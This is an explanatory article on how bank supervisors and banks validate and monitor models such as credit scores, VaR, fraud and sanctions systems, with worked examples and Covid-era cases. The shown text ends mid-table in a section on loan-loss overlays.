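# What bank supervisors' model failure cases reveal about monitoring deployed AI behaviour

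## What is a bank model, and how does the public learn that one has failed?

A bank model is an automated system that turns data into an estimate, a score, an alert or a decision. Banks use models to choose who gets a loan, to estimate how much a trading desk might lose by tomorrow, and to pick out the few payments that a person should review. Government supervisors inspect these systems and the staff who run them. In the United States, three federal agencies share most of that work: the Federal Reserve, the central bank; the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees banks with a national charter; and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and oversees many state-chartered banks. When a model or the monitoring around it fails badly, these agencies and their counterparts abroad sometimes fine the bank and publish their reasons.

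Readers can follow most of the published cases if they understand four kinds of model. The most familiar is the credit score. When someone applies for a car loan, the lender's software uses their record of paying bills, their current debts and the length of their credit history to calculate a score that represents how likely they are to repay. A lender with a cut-off of 640 would approve an applicant who scores 655 and reject one who scores 620.

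Traders do not know tomorrow's prices, so banks usually measure a trading desk's risk by its value at risk (VaR), the loss that its portfolio should exceed only on a stated small share of days. A desk with a one-day VaR of $10 million at the 99% level should lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred, or two or three times a year. VaR does not measure how large those losses could be. Banks set a VaR limit for each desk. A limit breach occurs when the measured risk exceeds this limit, and the desk should then have to sell something or get a senior person to agree to a higher limit.

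Transaction-monitoring systems search customers' payments for signs of crime, especially money laundering. For example, American banks must report cash deposits of more than $10,000, so a shop owner who deposits $9,500 four days in a row may be trying to avoid a report. The system raises an alert, an investigator reads it, and the bank decides whether to file a report with the authorities. How much the system catches depends heavily on its coverage, which is the share of relevant activity it examines. If a branch's deposits never reach the software, even a perfect rule for cash deposits will catch nothing there.

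Sanctions screening usually happens before a payment leaves the bank. Software compares the names on the payment with government lists of people and companies the bank may not deal with, and holds the payment if it finds a match. Names can be spelled in many ways, so the bank has to choose how close a match must be. If it requires a near-exact match, the software can miss a listed Aleksandr whose name appears on the payment as Alexander. Accepting looser matches reduces that risk but also holds more payments involving people who aren't on the lists, which staff then have to review and clear.

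Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that a sound and accurate model can still carry high risk if the bank misapplies it. For example, a lender might use a score built on car loans to set credit lines for small firms.

### Who checks a model

Validation is a check of a model by people independent of its builders, usually before first use and from time to time afterwards. For a credit score, validators review the reasoning and data behind it and compare its predictions with whether borrowers repaid. Monitoring is the continuing check that a deployed model behaves as expected. Banks need it largely because of drift, the loss of accuracy that occurs when the world, the data or the users change after the model is built. A credit score built on data from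 ten years of steady employment may misjudge borrowers in a recession, even though its code has not changed.

People can also override a model, which means setting aside its output, or a control's warning, in a single case. For example, a loan officer might lend to the applicant with a score of 620 because she has shown proof of an inheritance. An overlay is a manual adjustment to a model's results across a whole portfolio, as when a bank raises its predicted losses by a fifth on every mortgage in a flooded county. Both are legitimate, but examiners using the FDIC's *Model Risk Management* (2025), a set of inspection procedures, check whether overrides have reasonable support, whether the model's users know about them, and whether management relies on large overlays.

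Escalation means passing a warning to someone with the authority and duty to act on it. An analyst escalates a backlog of unread alerts by reporting it to the head of compliance, who can hire staff or halt the business, but not by complaining about it to a colleague.

Banks usually arrange this work in three lines of defence. The first is the business that runs the system, such as the car-loan department. The second is the risk and compliance staff who check it, normally including the validators. The third is internal audit, which checks both. The Federal Reserve describes the auditors' role as judging whether the bank manages its models rigorously and whether staff carry out the policies. Auditors do not generally repeat the validation. On paper, this arrangement gives the bank three chances to find a fault, but each group can assume that another has looked.

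Whether those chances are real depends on what supervisors call effective challenge. In the covering letter to its 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve described this as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes, and it named incentives, competence and influence as the three elements. The 2026 text has a similar list of expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation to get something changed. A validator whose bonus depends on the trading desk has a reason to keep quiet about a fault, and a junior validator may report one and be ignored by the desk. FDIC examiners check whether validators have an incentive to withhold findings, whether anyone has adjusted the severity of a finding so that a model would pass, and whether a model that failed its validation is still in use.

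### The official definition, and a wider one

The best-known statement of these ideas is the guidance that two US agencies, the Federal Reserve and the OCC, issued jointly in April 2011. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve letter number, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) records that the three agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve calls the new text SR 26-2. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they excluded generative and agentic AI from its scope. They also say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. Lawyers at Davis Polk read this as a deliberate change, because examiners had long treated the 2011 text as if it were law.

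The definition of a model became narrower too. The 2011 guidance, as reproduced in the FDIC's procedures, defined a model as a quantitative method that used statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. In SR 26-2 the agencies dropped mathematical theories, added the word "complex" and excluded simple spreadsheet arithmetic. They also excluded deterministic rule-based software, which always gives the same output for the same input, unless a statistical, economic or financial theory underlies the rules. A credit score and a VaR calculation are still models under this wording. A system that raises an alert on every cash deposit between $9,000 and $10,000 probably is not, and a sanctions filter that looks only for exact matches almost certainly is not.

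Several of the most instructive failures involve the excluded kind of software. "Model" here includes that software, because a bank that relies on a fixed rule also needs to monitor whether the rule still catches what it should. A few of the cases come from securities or crypto firms and are marked where they appear.

### Examinations, findings and orders

Supervisors learn about a bank's models mainly by examining the bank. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments* reports that large institutions typically go through several examinations a year, with monitoring in between, and that banks in satisfactory condition generally receive a rating every 12 to 18 months. An examiner who finds a serious deficiency records it as a "matter requiring attention", or as a "matter requiring immediate attention" if the bank must fix it as a priority. Supervisors send the finding confidentially to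 the bank's management and board, describing the fault and what the repaired state would look like. The bank then proposes a plan, carries it out and submits evidence that it has done so.

If the bank does not fix the problem, supervisors can lower its rating, which is also confidential, or take stronger measures. The OCC's enforcement manual (2026) starts with informal actions, such as a memorandum of understanding with the bank, and then covers formal ones. Outsiders can read only the formal ones. From here on, "enforcement action" means a public order or fine in which an authority finds failings and requires their correction.

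Supervisors also run horizontal reviews, which examine one subject at many banks using the same questions. These are the closest thing in supervision to a survey, since a bank can be included without having done anything wrong. But the Federal Reserve gives the results only to the banks that took part, and in 2026 it began replacing its large annual reviews with smaller ones aimed at selected firms. Other authorities sometimes publish a summary without naming the banks.

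Even supervisors' own records can be out of date. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *The Board's and Reserve Banks' Practices for Following Up* (2026) examined 15 findings at 13 large institutions. Six came from horizontal reviews, and staff closed five of those only several months after the bank had submitted its evidence, because they waited for the next annual review. The 15 findings were hand-picked, so they can't show how common such delays are overall, but several Federal Reserve staff told the inspectors that they were frequent. A count of open findings can therefore include faults that a bank may have repaired months ago. Under principles that the Federal Reserve issued in October 2025, its staff now generally rely on a bank's internal auditors to confirm a repair, unless they have rated the audit department unsatisfactory. One official said that reviews of an audit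 department usually take place about three years apart.

The fullest accounts tend to follow disasters. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, a Senate committee and a House subcommittee held hearings that focused heavily on how many supervisory findings the bank had left unresolved, a number that is normally confidential. Legislatures can summon witnesses and obtain internal emails, so their reports are vivid, but they already know the outcome was bad and are looking for someone to blame. A bank that publishes its own post-mortem knows its systems better than any committee does, but has an obvious interest in how the failure is presented. Public orders are less vivid and focus more on the rule the bank broke than on how its software worked. Many are settlements, so their wording is partly negotiated.

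### What stays out of sight

Most of the written record is secret by law. The Federal Reserve's rule, *§ 261.2 Definitions* in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), protects examination reports, supervisory letters and anything derived from them, no matter who holds the copy. The protection doesn't cover final orders that the law requires the agency to publish, or documents that a bank wrote for its own business purposes, provided they contain no supervisory information. A bank can therefore publish a post-mortem describing its broken model, but it needs permission to disclose what its examiners had told it about the model.

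*Are Banking Regulators Special*, published in Banking Perspectives, traces the secrecy to an era when a rumour could start a run on deposits, and adds that examiners feel strongly that they need candid conversations with bankers. In testimony to the US Senate, Tahyar (2019) objected that confidentiality can also shield the supervisors, because Congress, scholars and the public have little information about their work.

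Published cases are therefore a lopsided sample of model failures. Suppose two banks install the same faulty sanctions filter. At the first, a validator notices in the second week that the filter skips hyphenated names, and the bank repairs it, leaving only an internal memo as a record. At the second, nobody notices for four years, forbidden payments go out, and the bank pays a fine that newspapers report. An outsider who counts published cases will find only the second bank's failure, with its four-year delay, and miss the one caught in the second week.

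So the public record consists mostly of failures that were large, illegal or embarrassing. Successes and most findings remain confidential. Published cases can establish that a certain kind of breakdown happens, and by what steps, but not how often, because the public doesn't know how many models are in use or how many faults banks fixed in private. Totals give some idea of what is hidden. At the end of 2025 the Federal Reserve alone had 457 findings open at institutions with $100 billion or more in assets, 121 of them at the eight American banks that it counts as globally important, and another 1,007 at community banks. These cover every sort of weakness, from loan underwriting to cyber security, and the public sees the totals but not which banks or faults they cover.

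How many failures become public also depends on how much supervisors write down, so a year with few published failures may only mean that they recorded less. Brookings' *Why is bank enforcement declining?* finds that, from before the pandemic to after it, formal actions fell by nearly half at the Federal Reserve and by about a quarter at the FDIC, while the OCC's rose by 4%, almost entirely because of a spike in 2024. Brookings doubts that better-behaved banks explain the Federal Reserve's decline, because the FDIC oversees rather similar state-chartered banks and had a smaller drop. It suspects the Federal Reserve of leniency. Confidential findings have fallen too. Central Banking's *Have regulators gone soft on enforcement?* puts the Federal Reserve's new findings at nearly 1,000 in 2024 and less than half that in 2025.

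A rule that will push further in the same direction took effect on 2 November 2026, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). Under the tests in the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), OCC and FDIC examiners may issue a matter requiring attention only for an actual violation of banking law, or for an imprudent practice that has materially harmed the bank's finances, could reasonably be expected to do so, or threatens the deposit insurance fund with a material loss. To support an enforcement action for unsafe practices, future harm must be likely, not merely possible. Lesser concerns become "supervisory observations", which the bank need not act on.

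Critics of the proposal argued that it would keep examiners from spotting risks early, and that weak policies and procedures can be leading indicators of financial trouble. In *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), the OCC and FDIC replied that the critics had not demonstrated this link and that supervisory experience did not support it. An overdue model validation or an unread monitoring report is a procedural weakness until it loses the bank money, so under the new tests an examiner will probably have to leave many such lapses as observations. A transaction-monitoring system that puts the bank in breach of money-laundering law still meets the new tests immediately.

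Insiders have occasionally studied supervisors' confidential messages to banks. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hirtle and Lucca (2016), in *A Peek behind the Curtain of Bank Supervision*, statistically analysed the language of such messages from the Federal Reserve to see which issues supervisors raised and why. Outsiders cannot repeat the exercise. The Volcker Alliance, in *Federal Reserve Supervision and Disclosure of Enforcement Data*, argues for publishing at least some figures, including how often banks fix weaknesses out of public view and how long supervisors wait before they escalate. With those two figures, outsiders could begin to judge whether a four-year delay is typical.

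## How does a bank check that a model still works?

The checks a bank runs partly determine whether it finds a fault in two weeks or in four years. The most obvious check is to compare the model's predictions with what happened. This works well for a trading desk, which knows its result by the next day. It is slow for loans and hardly works for money laundering, because a bank may never learn which customers were laundering money. Banks use other checks where this one is too slow or doesn't work, but a badly wrong model can pass any of them.

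### Back-testing value at risk

A back-test compares a model's past predictions with what happened. For VaR, the bank compares each day's loss with that day's VaR figure and counts an exception whenever the loss is larger. At the 99% level, a year of 250 trading days should have 2.5 exceptions on average.

The Basel Committee is an international group of central banks and supervisors whose standards national authorities turn into rules for their own banks. Its *Internal models approach* puts a model in the green zone if it has zero to four exceptions in a year, the yellow zone (amber in the current text) if it has five to nine, and the red zone if it has ten or more. The zone affects how much capital the bank must hold, meaning the shareholders' money available to absorb losses. Before any other add-ons, banks multiply their modelled risk by 1.50 in the green zone, 1.70 after five exceptions,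 1.92 after nine and 2.00 in the red zone, where the supervisor may also forbid them to use the model.

The zones exist because a sound model can have an unlucky year and a poor one a lucky year. If the chance of an exception on any one day is p, and the days are independent, the binomial distribution gives the chance of exactly k exceptions in 250 days:

P(k) = C(250, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(250 − k)

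Here C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. For a sound model p is 0.01, so the chance of no exceptions is 0.99^250, or 8.1%. The chances of one, two, three and four exceptions are 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%. These five chances add up to 89.2%, which leaves a 10.8% chance of five or more exceptions. So about one sound model in nine will leave the green zone in any given year.

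Now suppose the model is wrong and losses exceed its VaR on 2% of days, twice as often as they should. The same calculation with p at 0.02 gives a 43.9% chance of four exceptions or fewer, so the faulty model stays green nearly half the time. If each year's result is independent, it has roughly a one-in-five chance of staying green two years running. The table applies the probabilities in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* to each zone. "True coverage" here means the share of days on which losses stay within VaR, not the coverage of a monitoring system.

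| True coverage | Green (0 to 4) | Yellow (5 to 9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (sound model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

No single cut-off would reduce both kinds of error. If supervisors rejected every model with seven or more exceptions, they would wrongly reject only 1.4% of sound models, but they would accept 37.5% of models with 97% coverage and 76.4% of models with 98% coverage. The Basel Committee gives this as its reason for having a middle zone, in which supervisors should encourage the bank to supply more information about the model before they act. In the meantime, the higher multiplier roughly compensates for the model's low coverage. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest 98% coverage, and if daily results follow a bell curve, raising the model's figure by about 13%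 would bring coverage to 99%. Real markets have more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, so the correction needed may be larger.

The count also does not show how large the exceptions were or when they happened. A loss one dollar above VaR and a loss ten times VaR each count as one exception. Four exceptions scattered through the year and four in the same week both leave the model in the green zone, although the second pattern suggests that the model reacts too slowly when markets turn. A model that fails only in a crisis will pass in every calm year. The OCC's 2021 handbook for examiners, quoting the 2011 guidance, advised banks to look for clusters of exceptions and to test percentiles other than the 99th.

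The way a bank measures its losses can hide some model faults. Suppose a desk with a VaR of $10 million loses $11 million on its positions but earns $2 million in fees on the same day. Its net loss is $9 million, so the day would not count as an exception. The Committee therefore excludes fees and commissions. It also makes banks run the test twice, on the desk's actual result and on the result it would have had if it had kept the previous evening's positions, and uses the larger number of exceptions. A day with a missing figure also counts as an exception, so that banks cannot improve their record by losing data.

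Banks also test each desk separately, since a good result for the whole bank can hide a bad one on a single desk. A desk loses the right to use its model for capital after more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level, or 30 at the 97.5% level. Either limit is nearly five times what a sound model would produce on average. A desk can also lose that right by failing a second test, which detects missing risks even in a quiet year, when a back-test would find nothing. Each day the bank compares the profit that its risk model calculates for the desk with the profit that the desk's own pricing systems calculate for the same positions. If the two series have a rank correlation below 0.70, the risk model has probably left out something that moves the desk's prices.

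These triggers are unusually firm. For most other models, American supervisors let the bank choose the tests and thresholds. According to an OCC bulletin, the agency withdrew its handbook and 1997 guidance on credit scoring in April 2026. The current Federal Reserve guidance describes outcome checks and monitoring only in general terms.

### Checking a credit score before the outcomes arrive

Lenders usually treat a borrower as having defaulted after three missed payments within 12 months, according to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023). If a lender takes on 100 customers with an average predicted default risk of 5%, it should see about five defaults, but it can't finish counting them until 12 months have passed. To judge all the loans it made in 2025, the lender has to wait until the end of 2026, almost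 two years after it made the first of them. Even if the model is perfectly accurate, eight or more of those 100 customers would default by chance about one time in eight, and more often if a recession hits many of them together.

Slides from a 2006 workshop on validating credit models, by the OCC (2006), put the consequence bluntly: "Cannot wait for backtesting results". Banks therefore check whether the people applying today resemble the people whose records they used to build the model. The usual measure is the population stability index (PSI). The bank divides customers into bands, by score or by some attribute such as income, and compares each band's share today (actual) with its share when the bank built the model (expected):

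PSI = sum over all bands of (actual − expected) × ln(actual / expected)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If nothing has changed, every term is zero. Any change in a band's share adds a positive amount, whether the share has risen or fallen.

For example, a lender's safe, middling and risky bands might originally hold 50%, 30% and 20% of its customers, and later hold 40%, 30% and 30%. The safe band adds (0.40 − 0.50) × ln(0.40/0.50), or 0.022, to the index. The middling band adds nothing, and the risky band adds (0.30 − 0.20) × ln(0.30/0.20), or 0.041, for a total of about 0.063. By custom, an index under 0.1 needs no action, one between 0.1 and 0.25 warrants a closer look, and one above 0.25 may mean rebuilding the model. This lender would therefore do nothing, although its risky band has grown by half. If the three bands default at rates of 1%, 3% and 10%, the shift raises the lender's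 overall default rate from 3.4% to 4.3%.

As Folpmers (2021) points out, this happens because the index ignores how risky each band is. If the lender's customers had instead improved, with the shares moving to 60%, 30% and 10% and the risky band halving, the index would have been higher, at about 0.088.

One remedy is to weight each band by its score. The OCC does this in its slides for borrowers grouped by how much of their income goes on debt payments. The share of borrowers spending between 12% and 20% of their income on debt rose from 10.2% to 28.1%, and the lower-debt bands shrank. Those figures give a PSI of about 0.72, far above the highest alarm threshold, but the PSI doesn't show whether borrowers became more or less risky. The weighted average score does show this. It fell by eight points, which the OCC translated into a rise in the default rate from 5% to almost 6.4%.

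The usual thresholds have a weak basis. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, traced them to an example in a 1994 text on credit scoring, which did not tie them to any defined size of shift or to the number of customers. They simulated a million datasets for each of several settings. With 50 customers in ten equal bands and no real change in the population, the index still reached 0.25 in 24% of runs. It almost never reached 0.25 with 500 customers and a real shift whose true index was 0.1.

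The first result is a warning about small portfolios, and some banks have portfolios of fewer than 100 borrowers. The second is less serious than it looks, because a large sample measures the shift accurately, and an accurate reading of 0.1 is well below 0.25. But nobody has shown that 0.25 is the right threshold for rebuilding a model. Potgieter and colleagues propose that the bank decide beforehand how large a shift it can tolerate, such as five percentage points in any band, and then test statistically whether the real shift is larger. This test would give the lender above, with two bands that each moved by ten points, a clear warning if it had enough customers.

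Ordinary significance tests are no substitute, because they test for any change, however small. In an example by du Pisanie and colleagues, a lender with 100,000 customers finds that the share of men has moved from 50% to 50.5%. A standard test rejects the hypothesis that the population is stable, with a p-value of 0.15%, but hardly any lender would rebuild a model over half a percentage point.

Their review also describes how two changes can hide each other. If one attribute raises customers' predicted risk while another lowers it, the average prediction stays the same, and an analyst who watches only the average will miss both changes. Banks can avoid this by calculating the index for each attribute. They can also check the raw figures before sorting them into bands, since incomes can fall for some time before many customers cross into a lower band.

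Monitoring can also raise false alarms. Suppose a score treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a bad sign, and a new lender checks everyone's record before sending out advertisements. Every customer now has an extra enquiry, so customers as a group appear riskier, though nobody's finances have changed.

The index's most serious gap is that it compares customers' characteristics but contains no information about how they repay. If inflation or a pandemic makes people with the same incomes and records default twice as often, the index can stay at zero while the model predicts only half the defaults that occur.

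### Ranking and calibration

Once outcomes arrive, a bank can check both whether the model put borrowers in the right order and whether its percentages were right.

The usual measure of how well a model ranks borrowers by risk is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted than to a randomly chosen one who repaid. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Suppose two borrowers defaulted, with predicted risks of 12% and 5%, and three repaid, with predicted risks of 8%, 3% and 1%. The model correctly orders five of the six pairs of a defaulter and a repayer, missing only the pair where the defaulter had a risk of 5% and the repayer 8%. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83. Many banks report the Gini coefficient, which is twice the AUC minus one, here 0.67.

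Calibration is the match between predicted and actual rates. If the lender in this example doubled every prediction, the order would not change and the AUC would still be 0.83, but the percentages would be badly wrong. A lender that used those percentages to set interest rates and to decide how much money to put aside for losses would get both wrong, and the AUC would not show the error. Average calibration can also mislead, because a model can correctly predict 5% for the whole portfolio while overstating the risk of the safest customers and understating that of the riskiest.

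The repair depends on whether the model still ranks borrowers correctly. The OCC slides explain that a shift which changes every borrower's odds of default by a similar factor leaves the ranking intact, so the lender may only need to move its cut-off. If the distribution of borrowers changes shape, both the ranking and the percentages suffer, and the lender has to rebuild the model or seriously recalibrate it. The ECB's *Instructions for supervised entities on how to complete the form* (2024) require the large banks under the European Central Bank's supervision to report validation results for all their approved internal models. The ECB's *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019) include statistics on ranking power for default models.

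Neither measure covers the applicants the lender rejected. A bank with a cut-off score of 640 never learns whether an applicant who scored 620 would have repaid, so a model that wrongly rejects a whole group of good borrowers can still perform very well on the applicants it accepts.

To shorten the wait, banks compare new loans with how older loans were doing at the same age. If 2% of the original borrowers had missed a payment after three months and 4% of this spring's borrowers have, something is probably wrong, even though nobody has defaulted yet. The OCC's handbook recommended such early-warning measures to supplement the full back-test, not replace it. They will miss problems that take longer to develop, such as defaults on loans with low payments for two years and much higher ones afterwards.

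### A fraud model tested on later data

A model's AUC depends heavily on which data the tester holds back. *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (Uddin, 2026) tested several fraud models on a public dataset of 590,540 transactions, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. They included an LSTM, a neural network that reads transactions in sequence, and XGBoost, which adds up the results of many small decision trees.

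In the first test, Uddin split the transactions at random, trained the models on one part and tested them on the other. The LSTM had an AUC of 0.9205 and XGBoost 0.9021. In the second, Uddin trained the models on the earliest 442,905 transactions and tested them on the latest 147,635, which is closer to what a bank does when it uses a model built on last year's data. The LSTM's AUC fell to 0.8579, which means its chance of ranking a fraudulent payment below a legitimate one rose from about 8% to 14%. XGBoost's AUC barely changed, at 0.9004, so it now clearly outperformed the LSTM. Splitting the data by other proportions gave the same pattern.

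Uddin plausibly attributes the drop to changing fraud tactics, but the way the models were tested could also explain it. The experiment compared two ways of testing, each with a freshly trained model, rather than following one deployed model as it aged. When a tester splits data at random, some of the training transactions come from the same weeks as the test transactions, and perhaps from the same fraud schemes, so 0.9205 may have been too high. In either case, a bank that validated the LSTM on a random split would have expected much better performance than it got.

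Uddin's proposed alarm would not have helped, because it triggers retraining when the AUC stays below 0.85 for two months in a row, and 0.8579 is just above that. Uddin also based the threshold on the LSTM's own result in this experiment, which makes the degraded performance the acceptable minimum. A second proposed alarm tracks whether the model still relies on the same inputs, which doesn't require outcome data. Uddin expects it to give several weeks' notice, but the only example of it detecting a change involves a fictional bank.

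### Challenger models

A bank that had run XGBoost alongside the LSTM could have noticed their predictions diverging. A challenger is a second model that a bank runs on the same cases for comparison. It can be the bank's own simpler model, a score bought from a vendor or an outside agency's ratings. Unlike a back-test, this comparison can reveal a possible problem before any outcomes are known.

The OCC slides suggest comparing two models on a grid, with one model's grades along the side and the other's along the top. Borrowers that both models grade the same fall on the diagonal, and analysts study the rest, such as a company that one model puts in the second-safest grade and the other in the second-riskiest. Disagreement alone doesn't show which model is wrong, or that either is. One may predict default over a year and the other over five, or they may define default differently.

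Agreement is harder to interpret. If a bank builds both models on the same ten years of rising house prices, both will probably underestimate losses when prices fall, and they will still agree. The guidance reproduced in the OCC's handbook treated a close match as evidence in the model's favour but warned of a "false degree of comfort". A challenger is most useful when it uses different data and assumptions, although those differences also produce more disagreements for staff to explain.

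Challengers also help when a bank updates a model. The bank can run the old and new versions side by side and compare both with actual outcomes. The handbook advised that if the new version does no better, it probably needs further changes or a complete redesign before replacing the old one.

### Finding what an alert system missed

A bank has no list of all the money laundering that took place, so it often cannot back-test its transaction monitoring system. The OCC's handbook described a common alternative: examining activity above and below the threshold that triggers an alert.

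Above the line, where the model raises alerts, the bank measures the yield, which is the share of alerts that lead to a report to the authorities. If investigators read 1,000 alerts and file 50 reports, the yield is 5%. This figure is easy to collect, but it can be misread. If the bank raises its threshold and investigators then read 300 alerts and file 30 reports, the yield doubles to 10%, but the bank misses 20 cases that it would have reported before.

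To test below the line, the bank samples payments that raised no alert, and investigators examine them as if they had. For example, a rule might flag cash deposits between $9,000 and $10,000. The bank draws 200 at random from the 5,000 deposits between $8,000 and $9,000, and investigators find that four are suspicious. That rate of 2% suggests the rule missed about 100 suspicious deposits in that range, but because the sample is small, the true number could plausibly be between about 30 and 250. Even if investigators had found none, there could still be as many as 75, and a sample of this size will almost always contain no cases of a very rare crime.

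Sampling also depends on investigators recognising what they see, and it can draw only on payments that reached the system.

Planted test cases make up for the missing list, because the tester knows the right answers in advance. To test a sanctions filter, a bank can take 500 names from the official list and alter each one slightly, by changing Aleksandr to Alexander, dropping a hyphen or swapping the first name and surname. If the filter stops 470, the tester knows which 30 it missed and can check whether they share a type of alteration.

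The result applies only to the disguises that the tester tried. A filter that stops 94% of planted names may stop a much smaller share of real ones if the people on the list disguise their names in other ways. The result also depends on where the test starts. If staff load a test file straight into the filter, the filter can pass even when none of a branch's payments reach it. Entering a test payment at the branch counter checks the full route, including what the investigator does when the alert appears.

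## What happened when conditions changed and staff began correcting the models by hand?

In early 2020 the Covid-19 pandemic changed markets, incomes and borrowing within a few weeks, faster than any bank could rebuild its models. Trading desks learned within days that their risk figures were too low. Lenders waited much longer for evidence, and meanwhile their staff adjusted the models' results by hand.

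### The VaR exceptions of March 2020

*Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) used confidential supervisory data to count exceptions, the days on which a bank's loss exceeded its VaR. Nine systemically important banks in the United States had 57 exceptions in the first quarter of 2020, an average of 6.3 each. A sound model would have had about 0.6 in a quarter. The banks' existing positions lost $6.3 billion in total on those 57 occasions, with the largest losses in credit markets, such as corporate bonds.

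Under the US rule that applied in 2020, a bank multiplied its modelled risk by 3.00 if it had four or fewer exceptions in the past 250 days, by 3.50 if it had six and by 4.00 if it had ten. A bank that went from four exceptions to six would have needed a sixth more capital for that part of its trading risk. Regulators feared that banks would respond by lending and trading less during a crash, so they let banks cap the multiplier at its end-2019 level until 30 September 2020. This reduced the capital required for market risk by about $3.3 billion, or 9%. The regulators later excluded every exception between 6 and 27 March from the count. The ECB (2020) instead lowered a second multiplier, which it sets at its own discretion, to offset the automatic one, and promised to review the decision after six months.

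In effect, the American regulators overrode their own test. They argued that the market had behaved abnormally and that the models were not to blame. To check this, Abboud and colleagues ran several standard models on a simple portfolio of equal parts shares, Treasury bonds and corporate bonds. The best, a GARCH model, which raises its estimate of risk soon after prices start to swing, had six exceptions in the quarter. Historical simulation, which assumes that tomorrow will resemble a day drawn from the past, had nine. A GARCH model with week-old data and settings left over from 2019 had eleven. The banks averaged 6.3, close to the best of these models, on far more complicated portfolios.

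This is reasonable evidence that a better standard model would not have solved the banks' problem, but weaker evidence that their models were sound, because all the models could have shared a fault. Abboud and colleagues also note that banks tend to set their VaR cautiously high, which may have kept their number of exceptions down. *Evaluating Banks' Value-at-Risk Models during the COVID-19 Crisis* (Anderson and Mawhirter, 2023) found that exceptions came in clusters. In the data from banks' trading desks, exceptions in the past ten business days helped to predict further ones, and the link grew stronger during the crisis. Such clustering is a sign that models react too slowly, and the usual alternatives might have been no faster.

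The problem came back on a smaller scale in April 2025, after the US president announced new tariffs. Risk.net, a trade publication, reported in *BNPP, Deutsche among EU banks hit by VAR breaches in April* that BNP Paribas and Deutsche Bank had two exceptions each that month. Deutsche Bank's count over 250 days rose to four, the most that the Basel Committee's green zone allows.

### Why loan models lost their bearings

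In August 2020 the Bank of England asked 26 banks how the pandemic had affected their use of machine learning, meaning models that find their own patterns in data. Seventeen were British and nine were foreign banks operating in the UK, and together they held about 88% of UK bank assets. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science in UK banking* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) reports that around 35% of them, or about nine banks, saw their models perform worse. Half of the 26 nevertheless thought machine learning and data science had become more important to their future, and none thought they had become less important.

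The answers covered uses from customer service to credit and distinguished only small effects from large ones, so nobody can tell from them how much accuracy the models lost. They were also the banks' own impressions, and a bank that wasn't watching its models closely would have had little to report, so the true share may have been higher than 35%. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models used by UK banks?* (2021) concluded that banks needed more continuous monitoring than static validation and testing can provide.

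Two kinds of drift happened together. Data drift is a change in the cases that reach a model, such as a rush of loan applications from closed restaurants. Concept drift is a change in what the same facts imply, and it was probably harder for lenders. In past recessions, people who lost their jobs often stopped repaying their loans, so many loan-loss models use unemployment to predict defaults. Suppose a mortgage model adds half a percentage point to the predicted yearly default rate for every extra point of unemployment. If unemployment rises from 4% to 8%, the prediction rises from 1% to 3%.

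But in 2020, many governments paid part of people's wages, and lenders let borrowers pause their repayments. A waiter whose wages the state subsidised could still pay his mortgage. A borrower on an agreed pause had no payments to miss, however little she earned, so she could not reach the three missed payments that usually count as a default. The real default rate in the example might have stayed at 1%, or fallen. Bholat and colleagues list rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance, which includes such pauses, among the likely reasons banks had to recalibrate.

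Recalibrating was risky too, because nobody knew whether the support had prevented defaults or only postponed them. A model refitted to data from 2020 may link job losses to almost no extra defaults, and it will then predict far too few defaults in a recession without wage support. Banks still have to decide what to do with those data. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's banking supervisor, writes to banks' finance chiefs each year about what their auditors have reported. One of these letters, *Thematic feedback on accounting for IFRS 9 ECL and climate risk* (Bailey, 2024), found that banks generally decided model by model whether to include periods of stress. In many cases it was unclear whether anyone was tracking the combined effect of those decisions.

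Some of these models had problems before the pandemic. In its feedback on the 2019/2020 audit reports, the Bank of England noted that a number of significant loss models had already failed validation or been rated "needs improvement". Banks were already adjusting the results by hand, for example where a model's estimate of mortgage losses was too low.

### How an overlay can hide a model's error

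Most of these adjustments were overlays on loan-loss provisions, the money a bank sets aside for loans it expects to go bad. The international accounting standard IFRS 9 requires banks to set this money aside before any borrower defaults. For a healthy loan, in Stage 1, the bank provides for losses from defaults in the next 12 months. If the risk of default has risen significantly since the bank made the loan, the loan moves to Stage 2 and the bank provides for losses over the loan's remaining life. Loans already in default are in Stage 3. The basic calculation multiplies the chance of default by the amount owed and by the share of that amount the bank would lose.

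Suppose a bank has lent £10,000 each to 5,000 restaurants and 5,000 dental practices. Its model gives every borrower a 2% chance of default, and the bank loses 40% of each defaulted loan, or £4,000. Energy prices then rise sharply. Staff doubt the model can reflect this, so they add a 50% overlay to its loss estimate for the whole portfolio. Over the following year, 250 restaurants and 50 dental practices default.

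| | Model alone | Model plus overlay | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant defaults | 100 | 150 | 250 |
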